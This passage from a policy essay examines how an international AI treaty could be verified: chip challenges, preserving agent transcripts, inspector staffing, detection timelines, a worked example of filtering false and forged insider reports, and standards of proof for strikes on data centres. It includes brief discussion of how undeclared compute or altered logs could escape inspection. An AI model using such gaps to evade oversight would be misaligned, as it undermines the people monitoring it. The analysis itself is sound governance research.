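An inspector cannot tell by looking at a data centre's machines whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The web version of MIRI's treaty therefore lists technical checks, such as measuring power, heat and network traffic, or rerunning part of the declared work at the agency's own facility to see whether the results match. Belfield describes a lighter check, in which randomly chosen chips receive a cryptographic challenge. A chip that fails to answer in time may be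 busy with undeclared work, but the check does not show the auditor what that work contains.

Computer records can be much better evidence than a police station's records. The transcripts from OpenAI's agents let outside investigators work out what the agents were trying to do, while no committee could learn the purpose of a beating from a custody register. But the company keeps the transcripts and could delete or alter them. Under article X, guards could stop a lorry full of chips during the 24 hours before an inspection, but they could not see someone erasing a file, and the article does not require anyone to preserve records. Its drafters could add a duty to preserve them from the time the Council calls for the inspection, and could require operators to store a sealed copy of the most important logs elsewhere.

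Even with perfect records, inspectors could not settle every question. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that a chemical inspector checks whether a substance is present, whereas an AI inspector may have to judge whether an ability is dangerous. Tests of models can't yet determine this reliably. Scholefield and colleagues quote the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute as saying that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. This is one reason the draft treaties limit computing power, which inspectors can count.

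An employee's report may have nothing to do with computing power. It might allege, for example, that managers saw alarming test results and went ahead anyway. An investigator would need internal messages and private interviews with staff, and would have to decide whether the warnings had been clear enough to require action. The human rights committees have decades of experience with this kind of question. Arms inspectors have less, although the nuclear agency interviews staff when it assesses how seriously a plant takes safety.

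Companies will object that inspectors could steal their secrets. Belfield writes that the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for this reason. An AI model is also easier to steal than a factory, because a thief can copy the file containing its **weights**, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Governments also worry that an inspector might work for a rival's intelligence service.

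Proposals usually limit what inspectors can see. Belfield proposes that they examine only randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest data centres, to check that nobody has tampered with the remote monitoring. Under article X, inspectors could pass on only information relevant to the treaty. These limits are sensible for checking chips, but they would rule out most of an inquiry into managers' decisions. METR and Redwood Research accepted similar limits at OpenAI and could not examine how well the company's safeguards had worked.

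Staffing makes the problem worse. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million. Few people with the right skills would take such a pay cut for long. An inspector who left after two years could join a competitor of the companies they had inspected, and a promise of confidentiality would be hard to enforce.

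### Years against weeks

The inquiry into France took 59 months from the first letter to publication. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities go through a cycle every 6 to 24 months, so a report that took as long would describe systems at least two generations old.

A forbidden training run could be over even sooner. MIRI's treaty counts an H100 chip as performing 990 trillion operations a second. A thousand of them working at half that speed would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over three weeks. The 16 chips that anyone could keep undeclared would take about four years. The treaty therefore guards reasonably well against hobbyists, but the agency would have only weeks to find a hidden cluster of a thousand chips before training finished.

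Under article XI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI, an accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge another state's concern and five days to explain itself. France, by comparison, took almost seven months to comment on the allegations about migrant children. The chemical weapons treaty allows ten days for such a reply. Scher and colleagues shortened this to five because digital developments can spread quickly, and they think even five may be too many.

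Finding hidden chips or saving a log is urgent, but a judgment that a company repeatedly ignored its own safety staff would still be useful a year later, because the same managers would probably be making decisions about newer models. An investigative body could secure the evidence within days and then take several months to hear both sides. It would need permanent staff, since part-time experts who meet twice a year could not secure evidence that quickly.

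### How many reports would be true?

A channel open to everyone will attract mistaken reports, grudges and attempts to harm competitors. An invented example shows how much depends on checking. Suppose an agency receives 200 reports a year, of which 5 per cent are true. Its analysts apply a check that passes 80 per cent of true reports and 10 per cent of false ones, then apply a second, independent check with the same pass rates to the reports that pass the first.

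| Stage | True reports | False reports | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10 | 190 | 5% |
| After the first check | 8 | 19 | 30% |
| After the second check | About 6 | About 2 | 77% |

Most of the 27 reports left after one check are still false, even though the check is fairly good, because false reports far outnumbered true ones at the start. If all 27 concerned one country, they would also exceed article X's limit of 20 inspections. The second check leaves about eight reports, each much more credible, but by then the agency has discarded almost four of the ten true ones.

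The second check helps this much only if it is independent of the first. If both rely on the same source, as the two torture figures for Nepal may have done, everything that passes the first check may also pass the second.

Forged reports from rivals could do more damage than ordinary mistakes. A competitor or a hostile government can learn what analysts look for and write a report to match. Suppose that 20 of the 190 false reports are forgeries good enough to pass each check as often as true ones do. About 21 reports would then pass both checks, and only 31 per cent of them would be true. Better analysis of documents will not help much against a forger who understands the analysis. The agency would need evidence that the sender could not have produced, such as electricity records from the grid operator or samples it collected itself, as the nuclear agency did in North Korea.

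How sure the agency must be of a violation depends on what it plans to do next. Even a 5 per cent chance of a secret training run would justify a letter asking for an explanation, which is how human rights committees begin. A 30 per cent chance would probably justify an inspection, if inspectors could protect the company's secrets. But article XII of MIRI's treaty lets states take "protective actions" as a last resort, including sabotage and military strikes on data centres. If states launched strikes when they were 77 per cent sure of a violation, nearly one strike in four would hit a project that had broken no rule.

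The draft requires "credible information" for an inspection and "credible evidence" for a protective action, which does not separate the two steps clearly enough. Any protective action must be necessary and proportionate, and the Council would review it, but the draft sets no standard for how sure a state must be about the facts. The torture committee has also been vague about its standard of proof, but this matters less because its findings do not destroy anything. A treaty that permits air strikes needs to set a separate and much higher standard for them, and normally require an inspection first.

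### When a powerful state refuses

The states whose membership matters most are also the most able to refuse to join. Scholefield and colleagues say that a treaty would have to include the United States and China to be effective. Belfield thought in 2024 that an agency of American allies without China was more likely, because of general hostility between the two countries, Chinese anger at export controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could reassure its members about each other but not about China, the country many of them would most want reassurance about.

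Under the majority vote in one of MIRI's two versions, an inspection of an American or Chinese site has some chance of approval, but both countries may refuse to sign. The consensus rule in the other version is easier for them to accept, but it lets each country block inspections of its own sites, which are the inspections that would matter most. Automatic triggers avoid the vote, but soldiers could still keep inspectors out of a site.

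Supporters of a treaty can reply that refusing inspections has consequences. When North Korea kept inspectors out in 1993, other states concluded that it probably had something to hide, and they responded. Scher and colleagues also argue that governments would want inspections once they believed that superintelligence could kill everyone, since a secret project in any country would then threaten its own citizens too. That is true if governments come to share that belief, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated, or that it can control the technology better than its rivals, still has a reason to cheat.

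States that refuse inspectors might accept questions from a committee of independent experts. The committee could receive reports from anyone, ask a government to comment within a few weeks, and publish the question with the government's answer or a note that it gave none. Governments would have less reason to stay out, because the committee would need no right of entry and would see few trade secrets. It could not find a hidden data centre by itself. But if several insiders described the same danger and their government declined to answer, other governments would know where to direct their intelligence services, and legislators in that country would know what to ask.
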